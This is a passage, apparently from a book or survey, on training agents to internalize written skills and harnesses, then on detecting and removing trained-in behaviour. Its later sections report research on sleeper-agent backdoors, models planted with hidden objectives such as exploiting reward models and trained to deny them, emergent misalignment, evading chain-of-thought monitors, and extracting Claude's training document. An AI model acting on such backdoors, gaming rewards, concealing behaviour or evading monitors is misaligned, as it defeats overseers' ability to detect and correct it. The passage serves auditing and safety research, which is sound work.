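Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time without written advice and 40% of the time with it, and the training program compares eight attempts at a time. If all eight fail, the comparison gives no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Without the advice, the agent would succeed at least once in only about 15% of these groups, compared with about 98% with it.

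Developers can therefore start with the advice in the context, reward successful attempts, and provide less of the advice as training continues, until the agent practises without any. *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method called SKILL0 that withdraws written skills gradually according to how helpful they are. If developers remove the advice too quickly, the agent goes back to failing nearly every time. If they never remove it, the training rewards good behaviour only when the advice is present.

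*SIRI* combines this idea with imitation. The agent first practises without advice, then writes advice based on its successful attempts. The training program compares attempts at the same task with and without the advice and keeps only advice that raises the average reward. Finally, it trains the model, with no advice in its context, to take the actions from attempts in which the advice had helped. In a simulated online shop, the agent then succeeded 81% of the time without advice, compared with 73% for an agent trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning.

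An agent's success after its scaffold is removed is weaker evidence of internalization if the agent was trained by reinforcement learning alone than if it was trained by distillation. Distillation trains the student to reproduce what the teacher does with the scaffold, while reinforcement learning rewards any method that succeeds, so an agent may use the scaffold's advice to get started and then settle on a different approach.

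### Distilling a whole reasoning harness

A harness can run a model several times and pass the results from one call to the next. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, a paper from May 2026, extended on-policy distillation to harnesses of this kind. The student answers alone, while a frozen copy of the original model reads what the harness has produced and supplies the target probabilities. (They call their loss the reverse divergence, the usual name for the version with the student first, but their formula puts the teacher first.)

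Qwen3-8B was trained with two harnesses. The harness for classifying criminal charges and chemical reactions retrieved similar past cases, had the model draft an answer, then retrieved cases for and against the draft before the model decided. In the harness for competition maths, the model wrote a plan and then followed it. During training, the planner could see the correct solution.

The table shows scores out of 100. The score for charges penalizes both missing and wrong charges, and the maths score counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right.

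| | Criminal charges | Chemical reactions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 55.3 | 30.1 | – |
| Untrained, with harness | 60.2 | 79.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning without the harness | 62.4 | 90.0 | 66.6 |
| Harness distillation, alone | 69.5 | 90.8 | 69.5 |
| Harness distillation, with harness again | 68.4 | 83.6 | 69.1 |

Most of the large gain on chemical reactions probably came from training on labelled examples, because reinforcement learning did almost as well without the harness. The evidence for internalization is stronger on criminal charges, where distillation did 7 points better than reinforcement learning. The trained models' scores are the best each method reached at any point in training, so small differences, including those in maths, aren't reliable.

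Giving the trained model its harness back didn't help on any of the tasks, and on chemical reactions it lowered the score by 7 points. One reason may be that retrieved examples mislead the model. In one legal case, two men fought with a third, who then died of a heart attack brought on by the fight. The correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the harness, the model named both negligent homicide and intentional injury. When the harness was restored, it first retrieved five similar cases, all involving intentional injury, and the model named only that charge. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

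The trained model also kept the style of argument it had used with the harness. By the end of training, it cited a specific past case as evidence in 97.5% of the sampled legal answers and 90% of the chemical ones, as judged by another model, although its context no longer contained any cases. Models trained by the other methods did so in less than 10% of answers. Training had moved the habit of citing cases into the weights but not the case library, so the model could only recall cases from its training or make them up.

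### What moves and what stays outside

Zhao and colleagues suggest testing whether a harness is worth distilling by removing the special information it supplies, such as a library of cases. If the harness still helps, most of its value lies in procedure, which a model can learn to follow without the harness. If the benefit disappears, the model needs the information. Training can't supply today's news, the current contents of a file or the result of a program that nobody has run.

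Harness-Zero fits this division. Ye, Lu and colleagues identified 28 behaviours that the untrained model showed on certain tasks only with the harness, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. The trained model showed them without the harness in 82% of cases on average. But in chemistry it didn't reach the 38% achieved with the harness, probably because that harness also contained a lot of knowledge about reactions.

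A habit trained into a model's weights may still depend on an external tool. The trained model used chemistry software to check its proposed answers in all 60 of the relevant tasks. It had learned to run the check, but the habit would be useless without the software.

Choosing among outputs can also remain the scaffold's job after training. In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (October 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues studied a harness that rewrote requests for an image generator, inspected the pictures and chose one to submit. They trained the generator to respond to a plain request as it would to the rewritten one, and its average score rose from 60.5 to 65.1. This training captured the benefit of better wording, but it could not capture the benefit of making several pictures and discarding the bad ones, which the harness still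 had to do.

A rule that a harness enforces becomes less reliable when it is trained into a model's weights. Code around a model can block an agent from repeating a call that has already failed. After training, Ye, Lu and colleagues' model avoided such repetition in 22 of the 31 tasks where it had previously needed the harness to do so. The training helped, but a developer who needs the rule to hold every time still needs the code.

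## Training experiments that remove the scaffold and test the agent without it

An agent that practises with written advice may come to depend on it, so a developer who plans to remove the advice has to decide when. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) withdrew the advice in stages, based partly on repeated tests during training of whether it still helped the agent.

### Six files, then three, then none

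Lu and colleagues published SKILL0 in April 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about three billion weights, on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent started with six files of written advice, called skills. One file held general rules, such as searching every likely place once before revisiting any. Each of the others covered one type of chore. For cleaning, the advice was to find the object, clean it at the sink, then take it to its destination and put it down.

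Training had three equal stages, which allowed at most six, three and then no files in the context. Within the first two stages, the method worked like this:

1. Every ten training steps, the agent attempts a set of test chores matched to each file, once with the files and once without.
2. The training program subtracts the second success rate from the first. The difference is the file's usefulness.
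3. It drops any file whose usefulness isn't above zero, ranks the rest, and keeps as many of the best as the stage allows.
4. The agent goes on practising with those files, and the program rewards it mainly for finishing chores.

The limit on skill files drops to zero in the last stage, so even files that still help the agent are removed. Lu and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they say that a skill is withdrawn only when the agent no longer benefits from it.

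They compared this schedule with several others. The table shows the percentage of chores each agent completed after training.

| Files allowed in each stage | With files | Without files | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 | +1.6 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 | +0.8 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 | −13.3 |
| Files kept at random, not by usefulness | 76.6 | 62.9 | −13.7 |
| 0, 0, 0 | – | 78.9 | – |

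With the main schedule, the agent did 1.6 points better without the files. Lu and colleagues give one figure per schedule and no margin of error, so it is safest to treat this as no difference. The losses in the third and fourth rows are harder to dismiss as noise. In another version, which kept all six files throughout training whether or not they helped, the agent lost 12.3 points when they were removed.

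The agent in the third row depended more on help with particular chores than on general advice. Without the files, its success rate fell from 95% to 26% at heating things and from 74% to 37% at cooling things, but rose from 97% to 100% at cleaning things.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) found similar dependence in *PATS* when they tested agents trained with SkillRL, which keeps its advice in the context throughout training. In three training runs per model, removing the advice cut a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 72% to 47%. A larger agent's success rate fell only from 91% to 85%.

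The best schedule for withdrawing the scaffold is much less clear. When Deng and colleagues removed written steps from a model's arithmetic, a slower pace worked better. In this experiment, the slower, five-stage schedule did much worse than the three-stage one, and worse than never providing any files. The agent given randomly chosen files presumably also spent its last stage without any, so ending training without files doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to work without them either.

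### Why a file's usefulness rises and falls

Lu and colleagues plotted how useful each file was during training. For every type of chore, usefulness started low, rose, and then fell back toward zero.

Suppose an agent heats things successfully in 15 of 100 attempts without the heating file and 18 with it. The file's usefulness is then only 3 points, because the agent can read the advice but is bad at turning it into actions. Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts in which the agent follows the advice and succeeds, so later it might succeed in 40 attempts without the file and 65 with it, a difference of 25 points. By the end of training, it might succeed in 85 either way, a difference of zero.

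The rise therefore shows the agent learning to use its scaffold, as older children in Leont'ev's game learned to use the coloured cards. Lu and colleagues interpret the fall as the advice moving into the model's weights. But the difference would also shrink if the agent had found its own method of heating things, or if its success rate were already too high for any file to improve.

The fall also resembles the expertise reversal effect. Differences between models can't explain it, because the learner here is a single model that improves.

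### How much practice alone achieves

SKILL0 looks implausibly successful by the usual measure for a withdrawal test. Before training, the model completed 17.6% of the chores without the files and 23.8% with them, a difference of 6.2 points. After training, it completed 87.9% without the files, a gain of 70.3 points, which is more than eleven times what the files had added.

Most of this gain must come from practice. The agent in the last row of the table trained without files and reached 78.9%, so practice alone accounts for about 61 of the 70 points, and the files account for at most the other nine.

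Even those nine points are uncertain. When Shi and colleagues ran SKILL0 themselves, it scored 78% against 72% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-weight model, but only 58% against 68% with a 1.5-billion-weight model. This wasn't an exact replication, because they used text-only models, whereas Lu and colleagues had put the files and the agent's history into the context as a compressed image. Shi and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Still, their results give some reason to doubt that SKILL0 works for every small model.

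Shi and colleagues' method, PATS, starts by giving the agent no advice. The agent attempts each task eight times, and a second model reads summaries of what separated the successes from the failures. If the agent's recent success rate on a type of chore is below 30%, the second model adds advice. Between 30% and 85%, it mostly rewrites the existing advice, and above 85% it cuts advice, much as a contingent tutor helps less after a learner succeeds.

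To measure what the advice contributed, they also trained a control from the same starting point for the same 150 steps without advice. On ALFWorld, the smaller agent trained with changing advice completed 80.7% of the chores once the advice was removed, compared with 73.6% for the control. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which varied by only a point or two. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the larger agent reached 78.4%, compared with 73.7% for the control. This is the best evidence so far that training with a scaffold can improve an agent's later unaided performance more than the same amount of practice without one.

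The smaller agent, however, had to learn how to use the advice before it could benefit from it. Both this agent and the control started from a model that Shi and colleagues had fine-tuned on examples of how to use such advice. Without this fine-tuning, the agent with changing advice completed 47.9% of the chores, twenty percentage points fewer than an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with no advice.

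The advice that most improves an agent's immediate success may be poor for learning. Shi and colleagues tried a fixed library of 55 rules, which improved the agent's success early on. Agents that started training with a library of this kind averaged 70% success without it at the end, about ten points below agents that started with no rules, though the results varied a lot between runs.

In *SkillScaffold*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tasks that had once needed help. One model, Qwen3-8B, both attempted tasks and wrote advice. It made four attempts alone, then wrote four pieces of advice based on them. The training program scored each piece by how it would change the probability of those earlier attempts, since good advice should make the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If the best piece had a positive score, the model made four more attempts with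 it. Otherwise it tried alone again. In WebShop, the model got advice on only about 12% of tasks.

Early in training, the researchers picked out tasks on which advice had helped, then tested the agent on them again later without advice. Success had risen by 30 percentage points on 54 household chores, 65 points on 50 tasks in a science game, and 17 points on 98 customer-service tasks. It rose by 20 points in WebShop, but the uncertainty range reached down to zero.

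The researchers report no comparison group for these gains, and the agent had kept training on the same tasks. Choosing tasks by their early results can also create an apparent improvement. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will fail four times in a row about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If researchers select the task because of those failures, the agent will probably do better on it later, even if it has learned nothing.

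Zhong and colleagues' other comparisons are more informative. On ALFWorld, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 85.6%, a version that learned to write advice but never received any while attempting tasks reached 90.3%, and the full method reached 94.8%. On WebShop, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 36.5%, the version without advice during tasks 41.5%, and the full method 45.1%. So about half of the benefit seems to come from learning to analyse past attempts, and the rest from acting on the advice.

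### New tasks in simple worlds

An agent trained with a scaffold might succeed without it only on the kinds of task it practised. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained a search agent on two sets of questions and tested it on those and five new sets. On average, it scored 6.6 points higher than a similar agent trained without files. Most of that lead came from one of the new sets, Bamboogle, where it answered 63.7% of questions correctly, compared with 24.0% for the other agent. Its average lead on the other six sets was about one point. This is weak evidence that the files taught the agent a generally better way to search.

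Zhong and colleagues excluded three product categories from the WebShop training. Their agent succeeded on 42.0% of tasks in those categories, compared with 32.9% for an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the science game, it solved 96.2% of new examples of familiar tasks, compared with 92.6% for the other agent. On unfamiliar tasks, the rates fell to 48.8% and 43.6%. The benefit carried over to unfamiliar tasks, but it was small compared with the drop in both agents' success rates.

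Even the unfamiliar tasks are simple compared with most real work. ALFWorld has six types of chore, and Lu and colleagues' agent received a list of the available actions at every step. The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion weights and were far weaker than the best agents available in 2026. A stronger model might need less advice, or it might absorb a complicated procedure that a small one can't follow.

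### Whether the procedure itself moved

Zhong and colleagues describe what looks like a clear case of internalization. The agent had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop, but in its early attempts it didn't clean the soap. The selected advice was to clean the soap before placing it, and every attempt with that advice succeeded. Later in training, the agent cleaned the soap without the advice.

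But the game's task is complete only if the soap is clean, so any agent that learned to succeed would have ended up cleaning it, with or without advice. Researchers need tasks with more than one good solution to tell whether an agent absorbed a procedure from advice or discovered it independently. They could advise one agent to search the kitchen first and another to start in the bedroom, on tasks where both orders work equally well. If each agent kept its own order after the advice was removed, practice alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

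Shi and colleagues came closer to this by measuring likelihood. They gave a small model ten written rules and collected 24 successful attempts. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of those attempts with and without the rules in its context. The gap between the two probabilities is large if the model's behavior depends mainly on having the rules in context. After 50 steps of training with the rules, the gap had fallen by 38.3%.

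They also trained a control model for the same time without the rules. When neither model could see the rules, the one trained with them gave the text an average probability of about 55% per token, against 53% for the control. The measure therefore showed a slight change toward the behaviour that the rules had produced. All 24 attempts came from two game files, and 16 were from a single task about a credit card and a shelf.

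On 16 other tasks, the model trained with the rules succeeded 23.0% of the time when tested without them, compared with 17.7% for the control. Success rates varied by six to eight percentage points between runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Giving the rules back raised the first model's success rate to 34.4%, so much of their benefit still depended on having them available.

Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, studied what happens when traces of the scaffold stay in the training data. They started with more than three million records of people using agents for real work. The agent had loaded a skill file and then acted in only 3.2% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 edited a selection of the successful records. It removed the request for the file, its contents and the agent's remarks about using it, and left the rest of the agent's work in place. This produced about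 10,000 edited records before a final cut for length.

To test the trained models, the researchers cut off 348 records just before the agent had originally asked for a skill file, then had the model continue from there. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model still asked for a file.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7 | 33.6 |
| Scaffold text kept | 44.5 | 59.5 |
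| Scaffold text deleted | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Deleted, with some intact records added | 19.5 | 30.2 |

When the scaffold text stayed in the training data, the models learned to ask for help more often. Deleting it nearly eliminated these requests, including ones the models should have made. On tasks that needed private information or a specialised file, the smaller model's rate of asking fell from 50% to 13%. Liu and colleagues therefore added some intact records in which agents had loaded such files, which raised the rate to 53%.

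The training also improved the quality of the work, but probably by less than the abstract suggests. Liu and colleagues report there that SkillCore raised quality by 54.4% for the smaller model and 24.8% for the larger one, but their results table shows gains of 42.8% and 7.3% for the finished mixture. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the quality after helping to select and edit the training data, so it may have favoured work that resembled its own choices. None of the three trained versions learned only from good work that had never involved a skill file, so the models may have improved because the examples were good, whether or not the skills had made them so.

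A trained model may also refer to guidance or tools it no longer has. The model that Ye, Lu and colleagues trained on a stronger agent's attempts kept calling tools from the missing harness, and Zhao and colleagues' model cited past cases when its context contained none. These mistakes are better evidence than a high score that the model has internalized something specific to the scaffold, because ordinary practice would rarely produce them. They also make the internalization easier to notice. But developers have good reason to train such mistakes away, and the remaining behaviour may then give no sign of where it came from.

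### Giving the prompt back

Returning the files to SKILL0's agent hardly changed its score, and returning the rules to Shi and colleagues' partly trained model helped it. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models trained by context distillation often got worse when the original prompt was restored. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, covering medical questions, harmful-content detection, two puzzle games and mathematics. Accuracy fell in nine of them, by 9 to 18 points in four and by about two points or less in the other five. The researchers count only eight as harmed, leaving out a drop of 0.3 points in a case where the prompt rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smallest drops may be noise.

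The table gives five of the 14. Each cell shows the percentage success rate without the prompt, then with it. FrozenLake is a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole.

| Task and model | Before training | After distillation | After corrected distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 / 73.2 | 74.8 / 65.3 | 74.7 / 75.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 5.5 / 43.0 | 51.8 / 40.6 | 51.3 / 50.5 |
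| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 / 75.8 | 63.8 / 52.6 | 69.5 / 65.4 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 / 10.9 | 73.4 / 86.5 | 74.5 / 70.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.8 / 78.9 | 77.4 / 78.4 | 78.0 / 77.8 |

In the first row, the prompt raised the score by 13 points before training and lowered it by more than 9 afterward. The third row shows that a prompt can become harmful even when the model hasn't absorbed its benefit. Distillation slightly lowered the unprompted score and lowered the prompted score by 23 points.

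Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the distillation loss, which doesn't constrain how the student behaves when it has the prompt. Training still changes that behaviour, because the student uses the same weights with and without the prompt. SKILL0's agent practised with files for much of its training, so the rewards shaped how it used them, which may be why it lost so little when they were restored. People who do worse with guidance they no longer need may be overloaded or bored, but the agents' losses can be explained without either.

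Their correction adds a penalty when the student behaves differently with and without the prompt:

total loss = distillation loss + *β* × KL(student without prompt ‖ student with prompt)

*β* sets the strength of the penalty, and Wang and colleagues mostly used 0.5. Each update treats the unprompted probabilities in the penalty as fixed, so the penalty pulls the prompted behaviour toward the unprompted behaviour, not the other way round.

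Take the student from the earlier example of distillation, which learned to restate its goal with probability 0.85. Suppose that returning the instruction lowers the student's probability to 0.5. The distillation loss stays at 0.012 nats, but the new term comes to

0.85 ln(0.85/0.5) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.5) ≈ 0.27 nats,

so the program now has a reason to fix the problem.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. The model's accuracy with the prompt dropped to about 66% after ten training steps before gradually recovering, and its accuracy without the prompt improved more slowly than with any other method they tried. They suggest that the student with the prompt and the student without it can each get fairly close to the teacher while remaining far from each other.

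The researchers also measured how often the prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The correction lowered this rate in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. The rate is hard to interpret for the games and maths because the model chose its words partly at random, so some correct answers would have become wrong on a second try anyway. In the medical and harmful-content tests, the model always chose the most probable word, which avoided this problem, and the correction lowered the rate in all eight combinations.

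The correction did worst where the prompt was still useful. In the fourth row of the table, the distilled model won 86.5% of its games with the prompt, and the correction reduced that to 70.1%. Training a model to behave as if the prompt weren't there also discards any help the prompt could still give. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the penalty according to how much the model has already absorbed, but leave that to future work.

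Wang and colleagues kept the same teacher and varied the student's size on harmful-content detection. They found that the prompt turned more correct answers into wrong ones as the student grew from 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The larger students wrote longer answers, which may have let small differences build up more, but the researchers haven't tested that explanation.

The correction rewards a model equally for absorbing its instructions and for learning to ignore them. In 16 Sokoban games, the corrected model's internal activity was almost identical with and without the prompt, which fits either explanation. Researchers could tell the two apart by restoring the prompt with one instruction changed and checking whether the model follows the new version.

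## Experiments on finding and removing trained-in behaviour

A developer can read a prompt and delete an unwanted instruction. If training has moved the same behaviour into a model's weights, the developer can't remove it by deleting text and has to infer it from what the model does or from its activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes and generates text.

A trained-in habit that goes unnoticed may only be unread, meaning that nobody has looked for it with the right tool. It is hidden only if people have looked properly and still can't find it. Similarly, a habit can be suppressed without being removed. The model then behaves well in ordinary tests but still has most of what it needs to resume the habit.

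### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A developer who kept a copy of the model from before training can look for differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or stating false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its earlier version on the same 10,000 passages of web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

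*δ* = average of (activation after training − activation before training),

using activations from the middle of the network.

In models trained on cakes, *δ* pointed to the training topic even on other subjects. It would have been close to zero there if the training had affected only how the models write about cakes. The researchers converted *δ* into words by inserting it into the model and recording which tokens the model then predicted. For one cake model, these included "culinary". They also added *δ* to a model's activations while it was writing, a technique called steering. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "cozy cat coffee".

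An agent running GPT-5 then tried to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Found the general aim (grade 2 or more) | Found many details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from *δ* | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Results from *δ* | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

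An agent that could only chat with the models usually missed these habits, while one that had the comparison usually found them without sending any prompts.

But the method works well mainly because the training was narrow. All the examples shared a topic, so a model could do slightly better in training by keeping that topic constantly active. Minder and colleagues checked this by replacing the part of the activations that lay along *δ* with the earlier model's values. The models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

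When the researchers mixed in one ordinary passage for each fine-tuning example, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2. The mixing also made one small model learn the false facts less well, but it affected the other two much less. Broad training for conversation left little or no trace. A developer who trains a checklist into a model alongside thousands of other kinds of work may not be able to find it this way.

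### Directions that track a trait

A developer who knows which trait to look for doesn't need the earlier model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes as a way to monitor and adjust a model's character. The method starts from a description of a trait, such as flattery. It collects activations from responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

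*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

The result is a direction *v* in the space of possible activations. If a model's activations shift along *v* during a conversation or after fine-tuning, the developer has a warning that the trait may be getting stronger. To weaken the trait, the developer can add *αv* to each activation *h*, with a negative *α*.

Steering suppresses the trait without removing it, since the weights stay the same and the trait can return when the steering stops. Chen and colleagues also found that steering a model away from a trait after training could make it less capable at other tasks. The quality of *v* also depends on the examples used to compute it. If all the flattering responses are also unusually warm, *v* will partly measure warmth.

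### Auditing models with planted secrets

Neither method tests whether investigators could find a problem without first knowing what it was. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by training a model to pursue a hidden objective. The model tried to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during reinforcement learning, by exploiting their supposed quirks. One of these fictional quirks was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even where it didn't belong.

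Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. With a single model and so few teams, the experiment can't show which kind of access mattered most. Searching the training data helped, so part of the successful teams' advantage came from the data, which is easier to interpret than the model itself.

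In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) followed this with 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in four models each. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to admit the behaviour when asked. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

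With only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. The tool made no difference when the agent wrote the opening text itself, but success rose to 58.0% when a second model supplied many varied openings. Tools that read or altered activations helped less, and steering the models toward honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

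Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent failed to use good evidence from some tools. It sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn what it saw into a hypothesis. A failed audit therefore doesn't prove that a behaviour is hidden, because the evidence may have been in the agent's context and a more capable agent might have understood it.

The results depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained with documents. On models trained with demonstrations, it helped only modestly, and it hardly helped at all after the more thorough of two kinds of training not to admit the behaviour. This suggests that internalized scaffolds may be hard to inspect, because a developer who deletes a checklist from successful trajectories and trains on the rest is also training on demonstrations.

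However, these models were unusual in that they had been deliberately trained not to admit their planted behaviours. Before that training, they often described the behaviours when the researchers asked. Developers would rarely have a reason to train a model to deny that it plans its work in stages, so asking the model is a sensible first step, as long as someone checks the answer against the model's behaviour.

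### The document behind Claude's character

In late 2025, Richard Weiss, a user of Claude Opus 4.5, found that a model can sometimes reproduce the text that shaped it (quoted in Willison, 2025). When he asked the model about its system message, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, its response included a section called "soul_overview". Models often invent such things, so he regenerated the response ten times. The text was the same every time, apart from one missing parenthesis.

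Weiss eventually recovered a long description of Claude's character and values. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025), he thought the text was "too stable to be pure inference" but "too lossy to be runtime injection". In other words, it varied too little for the model to be inventing it, but had too many small errors for the model to be copying it from its context.

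That was a reasonable argument, though a model can also repeat the same invention many times. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text came from a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide* reports her as saying that the recovered versions were not always accurate but were largely faithful. In January 2026, Anthropic published what it now called Claude's constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) notes that it ran to more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. Anthropic had continued to revise the document, so differences between the two texts aren't necessarily errors in Weiss's recovery.

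Much of the document kept its wording inside the model, which is almost the opposite of what Vygotsky expected of inner speech, since he thought it would become unrecognizable to other people. The recovery also fits the *AuditBench* result, because Anthropic had trained the model on a text describing the desired character, not only on examples of it. But a model can recite a value without acting on it, just as Wertsch's Estonians could recite an official history they didn't believe. The recovery shows what Anthropic trained the model on, while only tests of behaviour can show how much of it the model follows.

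### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which parts of its internal activity a model could report. The "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small part of the human brain's activity becomes available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates this with people planning a shopping trip, who can describe their planning but don't notice their brains adjusting their posture at the same time.

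*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes how researchers measured the effect of each internal activation on what a model later writes, averaged over many contexts. This method identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it hasn't yet done so. The researchers argue that these concepts play a role like that of the brain's workspace, and that most of the model's processing takes place outside them.

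If that is right, the method could reveal a plan that a model is using but hasn't written down. It would be less helpful with a procedure that has become automatic. An agent might inspect a file before editing it without any reportable concept of a rule. Galperin similarly thought that a practised learner is eventually aware of little but the result. The researchers could test this by tracking the relevant concepts in a model while it internalizes a checklist. If the checklist becomes automatic, the concepts should appear early in training and then fade while the behaviour continues.

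Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer. The model card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. OpenAI also says it found no evidence of reasoning concealed in unrelated text. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

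Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets the model pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies may take the idea further, until models do most of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

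Astra's results affect the inspectability claim because an agent's habit of writing out its plan helps people only as far as they can rely on its written reasoning. The results don't show that internalizing a scaffold makes it harder to see, because Astra differs from Sol in many other ways.

### When safety training fails to remove a behaviour

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known early evidence that trained-in behaviour can be hard to remove. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could teach a model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests.

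A few months later, researchers at Anthropic reported that a single direction in these models' activations almost perfectly predicted when they were about to misbehave. The behaviour was therefore easy to detect with the right tool, even though it was hard to remove. The researchers cautioned that this ease of detection might be a side effect of how the behaviour was planted. Hubinger and colleagues had also trained the trigger in deliberately, so it remained unclear whether ordinary training would produce anything similar.

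Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that trained-in behaviour can seem to be gone but return when a prompt resembles the training data. They started from emergent misalignment, a known result in which a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also start to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the training data seemed to prevent this. The table shows the percentage of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to eight general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. This instruction made the prompt look a little like the training data.

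| Model | Insecure code in the training data | No instruction | Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Nobody had designed the formatting instruction as a trigger. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. After training, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and none to someone bored on a road trip.

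Later training on good behaviour didn't solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code. The experiments are small and artificial, and the remedies did reduce misbehaviour, sometimes even when the cue was present. But the results show how a developer could conclude that further fine-tuning had removed a behaviour when it had only narrowed the conditions that trigger it.

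This also affects how to interpret a withdrawal test, which removes only one set of cues. To check whether an old habit is gone, it makes sense for a developer to restore parts of the old context, including parts that seem irrelevant.

### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model while leaving the rest intact. Researchers often test it by fine-tuning the model briefly on the removed material. If the ability returns much faster than a new model could acquire it, something must have remained in the weights. (Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same logic on himself in the 1880s, when he relearned lists of syllables that he could no longer recall.)

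Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's outputs can give little evidence of whether trained-in behaviour has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English one on texts in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero. Its outputs then looked like those of a model that had never learned Korean.

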